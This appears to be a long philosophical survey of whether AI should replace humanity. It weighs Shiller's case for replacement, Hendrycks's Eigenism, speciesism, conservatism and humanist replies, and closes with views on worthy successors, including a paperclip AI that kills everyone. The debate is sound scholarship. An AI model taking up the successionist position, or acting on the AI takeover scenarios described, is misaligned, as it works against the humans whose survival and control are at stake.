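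The machines might have no welfare. If the probability that they do is *p*, the expected total from replacement is 1,800 billion times *p*, minus 50 billion. That is more than 600 billion whenever *p* is above 650/1,800, or about 0.36. So somebody who thought the machines would probably feel nothing might still have to favour replacement. At a probability of 0.4, she would be accepting a 60 per cent chance of a world without happiness, and after the last human died nobody would be left to correct the mistake. Many people would refuse that gamble even if its expected total were higher.

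On the person-affecting view, the verdict reverses. Whether any particular future human or machine exists depends on our choice, so the view leaves their welfare out of the comparison. It counts only the loss of 5 units to each person now alive, which makes replacement worse. But this is a fragile defence of humanity, because it also leaves out the welfare of future humans. If replacement made people now alive slightly better off, say because machines gave them a very comfortable old age, the same view would favour it.

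These sums also give a loss to people already alive no more weight than an equal gain to new ones, though the difference matters enormously to most people. If people now alive also have lives at a level of 60, they would lose 600 billion if everything were taken from them, but replacement would still come out ahead by 1,200 billion to 600 billion. In Simon Knutsson's thought experiment "Suboptimal Earth", discussed in the forum post *how do most utilitarians feel about replacement thought experiments*, someone can kill all sentient beings on Earth and replace them with new ones, and total well-being will end up perhaps only slightly greater. Traditional utilitarianism implies that doing so would be right.

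Shiller forbids killing people to make way for better lives, but his Beneficence Principle doesn't obviously rule it out. The principle requires that the harm to us be comparatively small, and almost any harm is small compared with the benefit of enough happy generations. The ban on killing presumably comes from the rights of living people. If rights can limit the pursuit of better lives, we can ask whether other considerations, such as the survival of humanity, can too.

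### Shiller's replies to three objections

Shiller grants that human lives may be valuable partly because they are imperfect, since someone who could never fail could never achieve anything difficult. But Shiller thinks it very unlikely that we happen to have just the right amount of misery. Parents don't teach their children to be bad with money so that they will appreciate solvency later. If it is good for a creature to face death, or to look for love and usually fail, the designers of our successors could arrange that too.

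This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that more suffering always makes a life deeper, but it is less convincing about achievement. Shiller mentions the possibility that overcoming self-imposed limits is worth less than overcoming external ones. A designed creature would not have chosen its own limits, but its designer would have. If it learned that an engineer had given it a stammer to make its speeches more impressive, it might feel insulted rather than proud.

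Another objection is that we could improve humans instead of replacing them. Medicine may cure ageing, and genetic changes may cure some of our worse habits. Shiller replies that starting again will probably be easier, because evolution did not make our bodies easy to repair, and fixing one fault may cause trouble elsewhere. He offers little evidence for this forecast beyond his impression that artificial intelligence is progressing faster than psychology. His better argument is that even a perfected human would need a lot of food and space. But that matters mainly to somebody who wants there to be more happy lives, and much less to somebody who cares only that whoever lives should live well.

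The third objection is that humans add to the diversity of the world, as gorillas and blue whales do. Shiller answers that artificial creatures could be far more varied than we are. He also thinks it may be unfair to create worse-off beings for the sake of variety, and that an artificial population could leave more of the Earth to nature than we do. This last reply is in some tension with a footnote where he says it is about equally plausible that we should eradicate all animal life, because wild animals suffer so much.

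Shiller finally concedes that we could keep a token number of humans in small communities. Humanity would still lose its place as the main bearer of civilisation, but would not be extinct. He doubts that preserving a species requires more than this. That may be true of pandas, because a few hundred of them can do more or less everything that pandas do, but a few hundred humans could not keep up thousands of languages, or staff an opera house and still have an audience.

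Shiller remarks that readers may take his argument as a reductio, showing that at least one of its assumptions is false because together they lead to an unacceptable conclusion. A sceptic could deny that we can build artificial minds, or that we could ever know we had. Shiller calls this very reasonable but precarious, because better science might undermine it. She could also say that we owe little to future generations, which he thinks extreme, or that something valuable about us is irreplaceable. He considers naturalness as a candidate, since by definition designers could not copy it, but thinks it would be ad hoc to treat it as a chief virtue.

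### From avoiding harm to giving benefits

A sceptic can accept that we owe much to future people. A tenant should not wreck her flat before she leaves, even if it will then go to a different tenant who could not have afforded it otherwise and is glad to have it. But she has no duty to put in a better kitchen for the next one. Similarly, we might have a duty to leave future people what they need for decent lives, which would forbid us to ruin the climate but would not require us to make way for happier beings.

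In a footnote, Shiller considers the related idea that we may have a duty not to make the future worse than its present course, but no duty to make it better. He replies that there may be no present course to measure from, because so much depends on what we choose. This is a problem for anyone whose baseline is a forecast, but not for the tenant, whose baseline is the state in which she found the flat.

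His point that benefits must be able to offset harms shows that benefits matter, though perhaps less than harms. But giving benefits less weight would not help humanity's case much. In the invented example, replacement gives the next generation 1,200 billion more units of welfare and causes a loss of 50 billion, so the verdict would change only if a unit of benefit counted for less than a twenty-fourth as much as a unit of harm. A better defence is that once future people are sure to have decent lives, we have no duty to replace them with anyone happier.

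Shiller could accept all this, since he never insisted on a duty. Putting in the kitchen would still be a kind thing for the tenant to do. But kitchens are easy to replace because a new one that works better usually gives people everything they wanted from the old one, and that may not be true of lives.

### Are lives interchangeable?

Shiller treats a future human life mainly as a quantity of welfare, so a life with more welfare can take its place. This is less shocking than it sounds, because the lives being replaced have not begun. A couple who put off having a child don't wrong the child they would otherwise have had. But they still expect to have a child, and everything around that child stays as it was. Replacing everybody would also end things that exist only across many lives, such as the Portuguese language, which no single couple's choice puts at risk.

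In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), William MacAskill describes a further difficulty for the view that only welfare levels matter. A world of very different people, all with excellent lives at levels between 85 and 90, would be better if everyone were raised to 90, because some people would gain and nobody would lose. If the same number of people were instead all exact copies of the happiest person, every life would also be at 90, so on this view the two worlds would be equally good. The world of copies would therefore be better than the original varied world, which is hard to believe. Digital minds could make this a practical problem, because engineers could find whichever mind produced the most welfare per unit of resources and copy it endlessly.

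MacAskill proposes that very similar lives or experiences add less and less value as their number grows, and that the total they can add is limited. Shiller could agree, since he says that something of value would be lost if identical creatures filled the Earth, however happy they were. But if variety matters, we have some reason to keep humans, who would presumably be unlike most machines. How many to keep depends on how quickly additional human lives lose value. MacAskill's default view is that value stays roughly proportional to numbers until there are a great many very similar cases. That might justify keeping far more humans than Shiller's token few, and it might also justify giving most of the universe to other beings.

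### Eigenism

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues against replacement more directly, by giving special weight to what is distinctive about existing people and communities. In *Eigenism*, Hendrycks (2026) imagines a mayor of Chicago who could sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer that experiences bliss thousands of times more intense than any human's. If the bliss outweighs the loss of the parks, a utilitarian mayor should sell. Hendrycks thinks this would be a betrayal, because the mayor's job is to look after a particular community, and the supercomputer has no connection to it.

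On his theory, a person or a community is a pattern of information made up of memories, values, relationships and projects. Other beings can carry parts of the pattern, as a wife carries years of private history that she shares only with her husband. To judge an outcome, an agent multiplies each being's well-being by its connectedness to the agent's pattern and adds up the results:

S = sum of (c × w)

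Here *c* is connectedness and *w* is well-being. An egoist sets *c* at 1 for himself and 0 for everyone else, while a utilitarian gives everyone the same *c*. Hendrycks wants something in between. He measures connectedness with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit. In the simplest case, beings who carry the same piece of a pattern share the credit for it equally. If only one woman remembers a song, she gets all the credit, but if a million people remember it, each gets a millionth.

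Hendrycks applies this to a huge number of barely happy AIs that share only generic things with us, such as a language. The AIs have to share the credit for these things with us, so their total contribution can never exceed a fixed amount, however many there are. They also take some of that credit away from people, who are happier. The change in value is proportional to the AIs' well-being minus ours. That difference is negative, so adding them makes things worse.

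But Shiller's successors would be happier than we are, so the same difference is positive and sharing credit with them would make things better. The part of our pattern that the machines would not carry is then what protects humanity. Suppose, with the levels of 60 and 90 from the invented example, that humans together carry the whole pattern, so that its value is 60. If only machines remained, the value would be 9 if they carried a tenth of the pattern and 81 if they carried nine tenths. Replacement has the higher value once the machines carry more than two thirds of the pattern, however many machines there are. That threshold would be lower still if human descendants gradually lost some of the pattern too, as Hendrycks expects.

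Hendrycks's formula rules out replacing us with strangers, but it could still imply that we should be replaced by happy machines that had absorbed enough of us. He wants AIs to join society gradually, by taking on particular roles and forming lasting relationships, and he thinks a living being is normally the fullest carrier of its own pattern. If he is right, machines may never carry enough of our pattern to replace us. But that depends on what machines can absorb, which we can't determine from the formula.

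The theory also gives strangers very little weight. In Hendrycks's illustrative estimates for one person, a spouse has a connectedness of 0.093, while all 7.8 billion foreign strangers together have 0.0049. On these figures, sparing one's spouse a day of pain would matter about nineteen times as much as sparing all of those strangers the same pain. Hendrycks adds that we have further reasons not to harm strangers, because everyone benefits from living among people who condemn cruelty. Even so, it seems odd to defend humanity's survival with a theory that gives most humans so little weight.

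### Is attachment to our species a bias?

Shiller suspects that people resist his conclusion because they are attached to their own existence. He says such attachments lead to well-known biases in favour of our own sex, race or species, and we must try to set them aside. If we can create a utopia of better creatures, we need only "have the grace to step out of the way".

Shiller is right that attachment can distort judgement. A woman with a dog in a show should not judge it, because she will probably overrate her own. People may likewise exaggerate how good human lives are, or refuse to believe that a machine could be happy. But the dog's owner makes no mistake if she admits that another dog is better and still takes her own home. Her love for it doesn't depend on thinking it the best. Shiller needs to show that attachment to humanity is like the biased judging, but he gives little reason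 to think it isn't like taking the dog home. The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought it reasonable to keep a valuable thing even when a better one could replace it.

The comparison with racism has another problem. A racist gives too little weight to the interests of people who exist and can complain of it. In Shiller's scenario, the happier creatures won't exist unless we decide to make them, so keeping humanity going would not deprive them of anything. The comparison would be more serious if engineers had already built the creatures, because we could then treat them unfairly.

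## The case for keeping humanity

Shiller treats attachment to our own species as a bias to set aside. People who want to keep humanity have defended the attachment on four different grounds: that humans owe loyalty to their own kind, that they are entitled to prefer it, that existing valuable things are worth keeping, and that humanity is valuable for its own sake. These grounds are easy to confuse because they all count against machines that kill everyone. They have different implications if people freely have fewer and fewer children and machines carry on. Nobody attacks anybody in that case, so anyone who objects to it has to explain what is wrong with it.

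### Loyalty to the species

The best-known defence of loyalty is Bernard Williams's *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He begins by denying that humans matter to the universe. Renaissance writers on human dignity thought that we mattered to it a great deal, and Luther thought that at least our wretchedness did. Williams thinks that people who look at the night sky and conclude that we are insignificant share the mistake, because they assume that we fail a cosmic test of importance, and he thinks no such test exists. Humans are important to humans, and he thinks that is reason enough to favour them. If we hear that there are human beings in a burning building, we send help without first asking how clever they are.

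Williams illustrates this loyalty by imagining aliens who are benevolent, reasonable and moderately good-looking. They have much more experience than we do of running peaceful societies, and they have found that too much self-assertion by a species is destabilising. So they propose to rid us, painlessly, of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some humans would collaborate, and others would resist under a banner such as "Defend humanity". Williams thinks we would understand the resisters' appeal perfectly well, because it resembles that of a small nation that does not want to be absorbed by a larger one.

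Williams then makes the case harder by supposing that the aliens know our history so well that they conclude our prejudices are incurable, and that nothing will improve in this part of the universe until we are gone. Someone who accepts only principles that any rational being could share might have to agree with them. If she hesitated, she could not rule out that her hesitation was just another self-serving prejudice. Williams says the only question left to ask at this point seems to be "Which side are you on?"

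This is a good question to put to somebody helping an invader, but it isn't an argument. She could reply that she is on the side of whoever is right. Williams shows that loyalty to humanity makes sense and that most of us already feel it, but not how much it should count. He admits that group loyalties often come with violence and lies about outsiders. A loyal citizen can also think her country ought to lose an unjust war.

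Machines also differ from the aliens because they exist only if somebody builds them, whereas the aliens arrive whether we like it or not. Loyalty may therefore be a better reason not to build a rival than to fight one that has done us no harm.

Loyalty seems to rule out helping machines kill or subdue people, but it allows for machines that live beside us. Williams himself suggests that humans and aliens too different to share a life could sign a non-aggression pact and keep their distance.

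It is much less clear what loyalty requires if people stop having children. Suppose the members of a choir stop recruiting because they would rather do other things with their evenings, and a better choir starts up across town. Someone loyal to the other members will respect their decision, while someone loyal to the choir itself will try to talk them out of it, but neither could call anybody a traitor. The burning building example relies on loyalty to people, which allows them to end humanity if they all freely choose to. The threatened nation example relies on loyalty to a group that outlives its members, which is a reason against their choice but hardly gives anyone the right to overrule it.

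### The charge of speciesism

When Page called Musk a speciesist, he was using a charge that the philosopher Peter Singer had made famous on behalf of animals. Applied to machines, it goes roughly like this:

1. Equal suffering matters equally, whoever feels it.
2. Being human is a biological fact, like being white or male, and it doesn't make anyone's suffering worse.
3. If killing a human is more serious than killing a mouse, that is because of the human's mental powers, such as self-awareness and rationality.
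4. So a machine with the same feelings and mental powers would have the same claims on us, and to favour a human over it merely for being human would be a prejudice.

Singer applies such tests to each individual, so some humans fail them. An embryo is not yet a person in his sense, and somebody with severe dementia may no longer be one. This reasoning extends easily from animals to AI. *The standard case for delaying AI* argues that a consistent utilitarian who cares about the very long term should not inherently prefer a future dominated by humans to one dominated by highly intelligent AIs.

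Williams answers that favouring humans differs from racism. When racists had to justify themselves, they claimed that black people were less intelligent, which, if true, would at least have been relevant to who should get a job. People who favour humans rarely offer a further reason, and would struggle to find one. It is hard to see what our having literature and technology has to do with our eating other animals and not each other. Williams also asks why rationality should count if being human doesn't. If it counts because we value it, then being human counts too, since we also value that. Replying that the universe is simply better for containing rational beings means judging value from the universe's point of view again.

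According to Grau's *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016), Julian Savulescu replied to Williams in 2010 that the difference Williams found between racism and favouring humans is an accident. A racist could treat race as a basic reason and offer no excuse, and somebody who favours humans could offer a bad excuse, such as that humans have souls. Savulescu also denies that critics of speciesism need a cosmic test, because they can appeal to what people value and to the badness of suffering. Grau responds that Williams was describing how these prejudices have usually worked, and that Williams acknowledged the difference does not prove that favouring humans is innocent. Grau adds that an attitude can be an accident of what we are like and still be very deep.

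Savulescu seems right that admitting a prejudice, or holding it deeply, doesn't excuse it. A landlord who lets flats only to people of his own race is still wrong if he admits that others would make equally good tenants, however deep his attitude goes. Savulescu also has a good answer about suffering, since pain is bad for whoever feels it and we can recognize this without appealing to any cosmic standard of value. But this bears on how we should treat machines that can suffer, and isn't a reason to leave them the world.

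Another reply in *The Human Prejudice* works for animals but may not work for machines. Williams points out that the only question about animals is how we should treat them, because they cannot ask us to justify ourselves. A white man who asked only how white people should treat black people would already be prejudiced, since black people can answer back. Capable machines might be able to answer back too. Williams recognizes that this ability matters, and says that anyone who met the aliens he imagines and asked only how we should treat them would have seriously underestimated the problem.

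The best answer to the charge is that people can favour humans without denying that machines matter. Grau thinks that being human is one of several things that can count morally, and that a nonhuman could in some circumstances have a moral status equal to or higher than a human's. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander asks whether it was racist of Native Americans not to want English colonists to wipe them out. It plainly was not. But the comparison only supports resisting machines that would destroy us, not machines that harm nobody and merely outlast us.

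### Preferring one's own kind

In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery (2025) says she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own relatives. She would not have her family killed or sterilised so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and she complains that successionists deny this preference altogether. She does not claim that only biological humans have value, and agrees that such a claim would be hard to justify.

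This is a more modest reason than loyalty. The resisters in Williams's story think other humans ought to join them, whereas Panickssery says in the comments that it would be weird to tell other people to prefer her family to their own. She only expects that most people also want their descendants to exist, and she hopes to work with them.

One advantage of this modesty is that nobody can refute her by showing that machines would be better, since she never said they would be worse. *Alignment and succession* defends a similar attitude, which it calls "territoriality": people may have goals just because they have them, without justifying them in "objective" language. The disadvantage is that an engineer who would rather leave the world to his machines can defend his preference in the same way, so although she can outvote him, she has no grounds for telling him he is making a mistake.

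One commenter on Panickssery's post replied that people also have a hardwired preference for hurting those who oppose them, and that this preference is worth resisting. This fairly answers anyone who thinks a preference must be good because it is natural. But we resist the wish to hurt our opponents because acting on it harms them. Wanting our own kind to continue need not harm anyone, at least if no machines already exist that would be worse off as a result.

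The comparison with family shows that partiality is not always prejudice. In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) describe a pier with two strangers drowning on one side and your brother drowning on the other. Most people would allow you to save your brother. But if the one person were instead a stranger of your own race, and the two were not, shared race would not excuse leaving the two to drown. Pugh and colleagues suggest that partiality is justified only when it rests on an attachment that is valuable in some way. So the family case alone can't settle whether favouring humanity is like favouring a brother or like favouring a race.

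Humanity is unlike a family in several ways. People favour their relatives largely because they have shared a life with them, and nobody has shared a life with eight billion people. All humans arguably share less personal things, such as similar bodies and a common past, but a machine that had worked beside you for twenty years and remembered your children's names might have shared more of your life than a stranger on another continent has. If shared lives are what justify partiality, some machines could have a better claim to yours than some humans do.

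Partiality to family also has limits. A head teacher may leave her house to her son, but she mustn't give him the exam answers. Similarly, people may devote their own time and money to raising human children, but if sentient machines already existed, laws that kept them from ever owning anything would be much harder to justify.

The comparison is least helpful if humanity dies out voluntarily, because families often die out this way. When the last of the cousins has no children, a surname disappears, and few people think anyone has betrayed the family. Sterilising one's relatives is so terrible because somebody does it to them. If they decide not to have children, someone who loves them may be disappointed but has no complaint against them. Panickssery would like our actual descendants to spread across the planets, and her wish counts against letting humanity end. It counts as any widely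 shared wish does, so it would count for less if fewer people shared it.

Panickssery would accept very gradual change that led to improved humans, if each generation came from the one before and the earlier generation endorsed the later. She compares this to our own evolution from chimps, and contrasts it with a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat and the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. She is unsure whether she would edit her own genes, one at a time, until she had become her own remote descendant, but thinks she might if she could reflect on each step. She thinks it would be worth trying to build a worthy AI successor if human extinction were nearly inevitable, but she rejects choosing the successor when we could have had descendants.

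Machines could also exist beside us. One commenter proposed giving everything within a billion light years to people who want ordinary human lives, and the rest to people with grander and more impartial plans. Another objected that the first group don't want to risk everything they care about for somebody else's small chance of utopia. This objection seems right, because humans would have no way to enforce even such a generous deal against a civilisation that owned nearly all the galaxies.

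### Keeping what already exists

In *Rescuing conservatism*, G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable, even when something of greater value could replace it. This ground for keeping humanity has less to do with whose side anyone is on. He thinks we can value a thing as the particular thing it is, and not only for how much value it has. We can also value a thing because of its special relation to us.

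Pugh and colleagues give two examples of why we might keep something rather than replace it with something better. If we could build a grander Great Pyramid, but only on the site of the existing one, we might have good reason to leave the existing one standing. A family might keep a barely usable dining table because a relative they loved had made it. Both kinds of reason could apply to humanity. They quote Cohen as saying that humans are worth preserving because they have a certain form of value, and that we have an additional reason to preserve them, which is "that they are us".

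Cohen would not even want to remove all our faults. In a passage that Pugh and colleagues discuss, he considers a genetic change that would eliminate envy, and suspects that some bad traits are part of the humanity we cherish. He need not think envy is good to hold this view, since people can love a flaw in someone without thinking others should have it. Shiller, by contrast, regards our faults as a reason to start again with something else.

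This bias still allows some replacements. The blog post *Question of Conservatism* (2008) quotes Cohen as saying that we should not replace valuable things "even (within limits)" by more valuable ones, so how much the bias protects humanity depends on those limits. A simple way to represent the bias is to count existing value at some multiple of new value. In the invented example used earlier to test Shiller's argument, continuing with humans was worth 600 billion units and replacing them 1,750 billion. Doubling humanity's value would bring it to only 1,200 billion, so the multiple would have to be nearly three to justify keeping humanity. If the machines later spread to other planets, their total might be thousands of times larger than ours, and the multiple needed to match it would be too large to call a bias.

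A conservative could reply that it is a mistake to make calculations about things we cherish. This reply is attractive, but anyone who gives it needs another way to decide when a cherished thing can be given up. Otherwise she may have to keep a mediocre statue even when its site is needed for a hospital.

The conservative bias might also be an ordinary error. *Question of Conservatism* grants that nobody wants to exchange the people they love for better relationships with strangers, but concludes that love distorts our preferences in ways that are fortunate though not strictly rational. It objects that Cohen turns this distortion into a principle and applies it even to things nobody has a personal connection with. Pugh and colleagues suggest that Cohen's attitude may be merely status quo bias, the tendency to prefer the current state of things just because it is current.

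Suppose machines had run a flourishing civilisation for a thousand years, and somebody proposed replacing them with humans whose lives would be slightly better. Cohen's bias would favour keeping the machines. This is consistent, and many people will think it's right. But it means his reason for conserving what exists supports keeping humanity only while humanity is what exists. Once a valuable machine civilisation is established, the same reason supports keeping that too, so a conservative who wants humans to stay in charge has to win the argument before then.

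Some philosophers think we can explain Cohen's examples without his principle. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that people who judge actions by their results can count historical significance as valuable for its own sake. The old pyramid has over four thousand years of history that the new one would lack. If humanity is worth keeping because of its long history, that history is one value among others, and enough happy machines could outweigh it.

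Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, appeals instead to psychology. We become attached to things that are part of our lives, and breaking that attachment is painful, so we have a reason to favour things that somebody is attached to over things that nobody is. This explains the dining table case well. It is a weaker defence of the species, because the pain would be small compared with the benefits Shiller promises, and there would be no pain at all if the last generations cared more about their machines than about the idea of having grandchildren.

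If humanity dies out because people have no children, nobody destroys any existing person, so a conservative who cherishes only the people now alive has nothing to object to. She would have to cherish humanity itself to object, as someone might cherish the dialect of her village. A dialect can die out because children grow up speaking something else. Someone who loves it has reason to speak it to her own children and persuade her neighbours to do the same, but she can't forbid them to move to the city. Cohen's argument counts against a voluntary end to humanity in much the same way. It also readily allows for machines, because we can add something new to the world without replacing something old if there is enough room for both.

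### Valuing humanity for its own sake

The other ground based on humanity's worth, rather than on whose side we are on, is that humanity has final value. Frick (2017) defends this view in *On the survival of humanity*, and holds that the appropriate response to this value is to sustain humanity. The view also explains why it might matter that humanity lasts. If only the number of happy lives mattered, it would make no difference whether trillions of people lived all at once and then died out, or lived one generation after another for a very long time. Most people would think the long history was better. Frick can agree with them without saying that the Earth should be as crowded as possible.

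Finneron-Burns quotes Frick as attributing humanity's value to our capacities for language and rational thought, our sensitivity to moral reasons, our art, music and science, and our sense of history. But machines might have all of these. If humanity is valuable because of what it can do, it is hard to see why it should matter whether humans or machines do it. The philosopher Toby Ord is content with this result, and says that his term "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to.

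Finneron-Burns is not satisfied with it and draws on Williams. It matters to us whether humans or robots wrote the music, because we feel kinship with our own kind, even though it would not matter from the point of view of the cosmos. She therefore defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. On this definition, humanity ends if machines replace us, even if they do everything we do. She adds that it is no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to die out.

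That last claim is hard to accept. If the machines were sentient and happy, a planet full of their friendships and concerts would surely be better than bare rock, even for somebody who would much prefer human musicians. Borrowing from Williams also has a drawback. If human bodies matter because they matter to us, the appeal to final value has become an appeal to loyalty, which won't persuade anyone unmoved by loyalty.

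It would be better to say that our capacities explain why humanity is valuable, but that we value humanity itself, not the capacities. A woman may have fallen in love with her husband because he was funny, but she would not exchange him for a funnier man. This brings Frick close to Cohen, and Mogensen groups them together in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* as people who think humanity is something to conserve. A machine civilisation would then be a second valuable thing, not a continuation of humanity. We could welcome it beside us for its own sake and still not accept it as a substitute for us.

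Frick's reason for keeping humanity applies directly to a voluntary end, because people would be failing to sustain humanity. Still, hardly anyone believes that the value of humanity could oblige a woman to have a child she doesn't want. It could give a government a good reason to make raising children easier. So this reason, too, weighs against replacement without forbidding it.

It also doesn't require that there be as many humans as possible, or that humanity continue at any cost. In a passage Finneron-Burns quotes, Frick says we have reason to ensure that humanity survives in a flourishing state, not that it "grimly soldiers on". A hundred million people could probably keep universities, orchestras and several literatures going, which Shiller's token communities could not. Frick also imagines humans continuing to exist, but with each generation starting from scratch, unaware that any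 came before it. He thinks much of what we mean by "humanity" would be lost. A small population that left all its remembering to machines might be in a similar position.

The philosopher Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong the human species come from the attachments and projects of its final few generations, and he is fairly confident that impartial reasons will eventually favor hastening its end. If he is right, people who want to keep humanity would do better to appeal to loyalty or preference than to its value to the world. Loyalty and preference are strong reasons to resist an attacker, but they may have faded if people have stopped wanting children, and they are much weaker reasons to continue when hardly anyone minds stopping.

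### A new humanism and the reply to it

Some people now publicly defend humanity against the successionists, whom they criticize by name. In September 2025, a symposium in New York on building a worthy successor to humanity drew people from several of the largest AI companies. Sigal Samuel attended, and in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) she calls for a new humanism in response. Like Williams, she denies that there is a cosmic point of view that determines what is valuable. She writes that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us".

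Samuel is nearly as critical of the old humanism as she is of the successionists. She cites Pope Leo's recent encyclical, which urges people to "remain profoundly human" and supports using technology to cure diseases but not to augment the species. She finds this insufficient because humans have never stayed the same. Farming changed the shape of our jaws, and algorithms are changing what we pay attention to. She agrees with the successionists that people will not look the same in a million years, and thinks humanists need a way to decide which changes to embrace and which to refuse.

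Torres goes further and opposes replacement by posthumans as well as by machines. In Salon, Torres objects to people who would consider the death of the last *Homo sapiens* very desirable as long as posthumans were there to take over, and puts quotation marks around "better" when describing the claim that posthumans would be an improvement.

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, sorts opinions about extinction into three main groups. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only if there is something bad about how it happens. On further-loss views, it is also bad because of what is lost afterwards. Pro-extinctionists think it would be good. Someone with an equivalence view would not object to humanity dying out if it harmed nobody, so anyone who thinks even this would be bad must believe in a further loss and say what it is.

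The successionists reply that humanism of this kind stops history at our own species. Vox reports that Dan Faggella, who organised the symposium, told his audience they could tie their moral aspirations "eternally to 23 chromosomes" (humans have 23 pairs) or ask "the cosmic questions". The complaint has some force, because if an earlier hominid had believed that its own kind must never give way to another, and had been able to act on that belief, none of us would be here.

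But it is mainly a complaint against people who think that all value lies in some fixed set of human traits. Samuel doesn't think this, and neither does Panickssery, who would accept almost any descendants if they arrived slowly enough and with their parents' blessing. Loyalty and affection also have little to do with genes. Someone can want English folk song to survive without believing that only people of English descent can sing it. And we can be glad that the hominid did not stand in our way, yet deny that it had a duty to make room for us, because nobody would have wronged us by preventing us from ever existing.

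The reply is more troublesome for Torres. If humans survive for another million years, they may well evolve into a different species without interference, and at no point will one group replace another. It would be strange to object to that. But if slow change is acceptable, the objection to posthumans must be about something else, such as how fast the change happens or whether people have a say in it. In the Salon scenario, posthumans appear while ordinary people are still alive, and the ordinary people then die out. Every kind of humanist can object if this happens because the posthumans have taken all the land, but if it happens because ordinary people's children would all rather be posthuman, loyalty to one's own kind is less obviously a reason to stop them.

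## The view that it depends on the successor and on how it takes over

Someone can hope that humanity lasts and still think some successors would be far better than others. On the conditional view, whether AI replacing us would be a tragedy depends on what the machines are like and how they come to power.

Scott Alexander describes two possible futures in *Should The Future Be Human?* In the optimistic one, AIs have recognisable hopes and dreams, and for a while they live peacefully alongside us. They and some cyborgs then settle the galaxy, while ordinary humans stay on Earth or die out, perhaps because they prefer sexbots to relationships. The settlers remember us fondly, argue about politics, and make art as incomprehensible to us as *Ulysses* would be to a caveman. In the pessimistic future, an AI that cares only about making paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips.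 It feels nothing, makes no art, and destroys all records of human history to use their atoms. Alexander expects something in between, which he might call catastrophic or basically fine, depending on the details.

### What the successor is like

One of these details is whether the successor is conscious. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagined a society full of technological marvels but with no conscious beings, and compared it to a Disneyland with no children. Competition could produce such a society without anyone planning it. Digital minds competing for work might save money by handing their arithmetic to a specialised program, then their planning, then their bargaining, until nobody left in the business felt anything.

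Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks a good future needs much more than sentience. In "Value is Fragile" (2009), he argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it inherits human values in detail, because losing even one of them can spoil the rest. For example, a mind that shared all our values except boredom, our dislike of repetition, might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. Yudkowsky has compared this to getting one digit of a phone number wrong, where a small error doesn't bring you close to reaching the right person.

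Yudkowsky's example of boredom shows that a successor lacking some of our values would be disastrous, but not that this is true of most of them. A civilisation without our taste for sugar or gossip might still be splendid, and nobody has established how many of our values matter as much as boredom. Yudkowsky's best reply is that a missing value matters more in a very powerful mind. A person who doesn't care about trees usually leaves them alone, but a machine that didn't care about them would destroy them when it rebuilt whole planets to suit its aims.

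A successor could also make a mistake by inheriting our values too faithfully. The essay Forethought published on handing off to morally reflective AIs warns against locking in the moral beliefs of people today, some of which may be as bad as the beliefs people once held about slavery. This conflicts with Yudkowsky's argument less than it seems to, because he also wants the future to inherit the ways people revise their values. But the two views will conflict if careful reflection leads machines to conclusions no human would accept.

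Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked in a 2018 post when an unaligned AI, one that does not share its makers' aims, would be a good successor. He separated this from the question of whether we owe the AI any moral consideration. For example, it is wrong to kick a dog, but that doesn't mean we should leave the universe to it. Christiano also thought that people who expect to approve of whatever AIs choose to do have been misled by comparing them with children. He considered it just as accurate to compare them with corporations, and suggested that an automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe pursuing some strange goal derived from profit. He allowed that this might be valuable, but thought it far from obvious.

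Still, he did not think that a good successor had to share our values. He considered, for example, a civilisation that had evolved in a simulation, much as we evolved on Earth. We could adopt the rule of handing our future to such beings only if they would have done the same in our place. If civilisations generally followed this rule, each could expect to gain, since none could know beforehand whether it would be the one handing over its future or the one receiving it. But it would be hard to find out what the others would have done, because beings who suspected a test would have reason to seem generous.

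Alexander's own list begins with consciousness. Its disappearance would feel to him like a loss, maybe a total one. He would also accept AIs more readily if they were clearly distinct individuals. Millions of copies of the same chatbot already run at once, but he is unsure whether they would be more like a nation or a hive mind. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Humanity’s Flight 93 Moment* (2026) complains that companies have since begun to train their models as a "swarm intelligence", which sounds more like a hive mind. A single happy mind isn't obviously worse than many, but it would have no one to befriend or argue with.

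He also hopes a successor will have art, science, philosophy and curiosity. An AI with almost any goal would need some of these. Even one built to make paperclips would need physics. But it might not develop music, which may be a by-product of how human brains work, and engineers who optimised an AI ruthlessly for one purpose might lose music without noticing.

Alexander doubts that we can avoid these questions by merging with AI. Surgeons could implant swords in people's arms, but nobody wants them to. A real merger would also rewire so much of the brain that it would be unclear whose brain it was. In chess, teams of grandmasters and computers could beat computers alone for about ten years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, but now the human adds nothing.

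Daniel Faggella asks instead what we would choose if we understood the alternatives. In a report that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted, he describes a worthy successor as an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would "gladly prefer that it (not humanity) determine the future path of life itself". About a hundred people discussed the idea in 2025 at a mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge, according to *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity's Future* (Today's General Counsel, 2025). Faggella said there that the successor must be conscious and must have autopoiesis, by which he meant the ability to evolve and generate new kinds of experience.

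Faggella gave his argument in New York that September. According to Vox, he compared consciousness to a flame that may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and humanity to the torch that currently carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further, and feel kinds of bliss that we can't imagine, he argued, perhaps we should let it. The audience applauded loudly. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the same audience that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing, and Faggella called him brave for entering the room. A biologist whom Vox's reporter met wanted humans to merge with AI, and accepted that only a select group of people would make it through.

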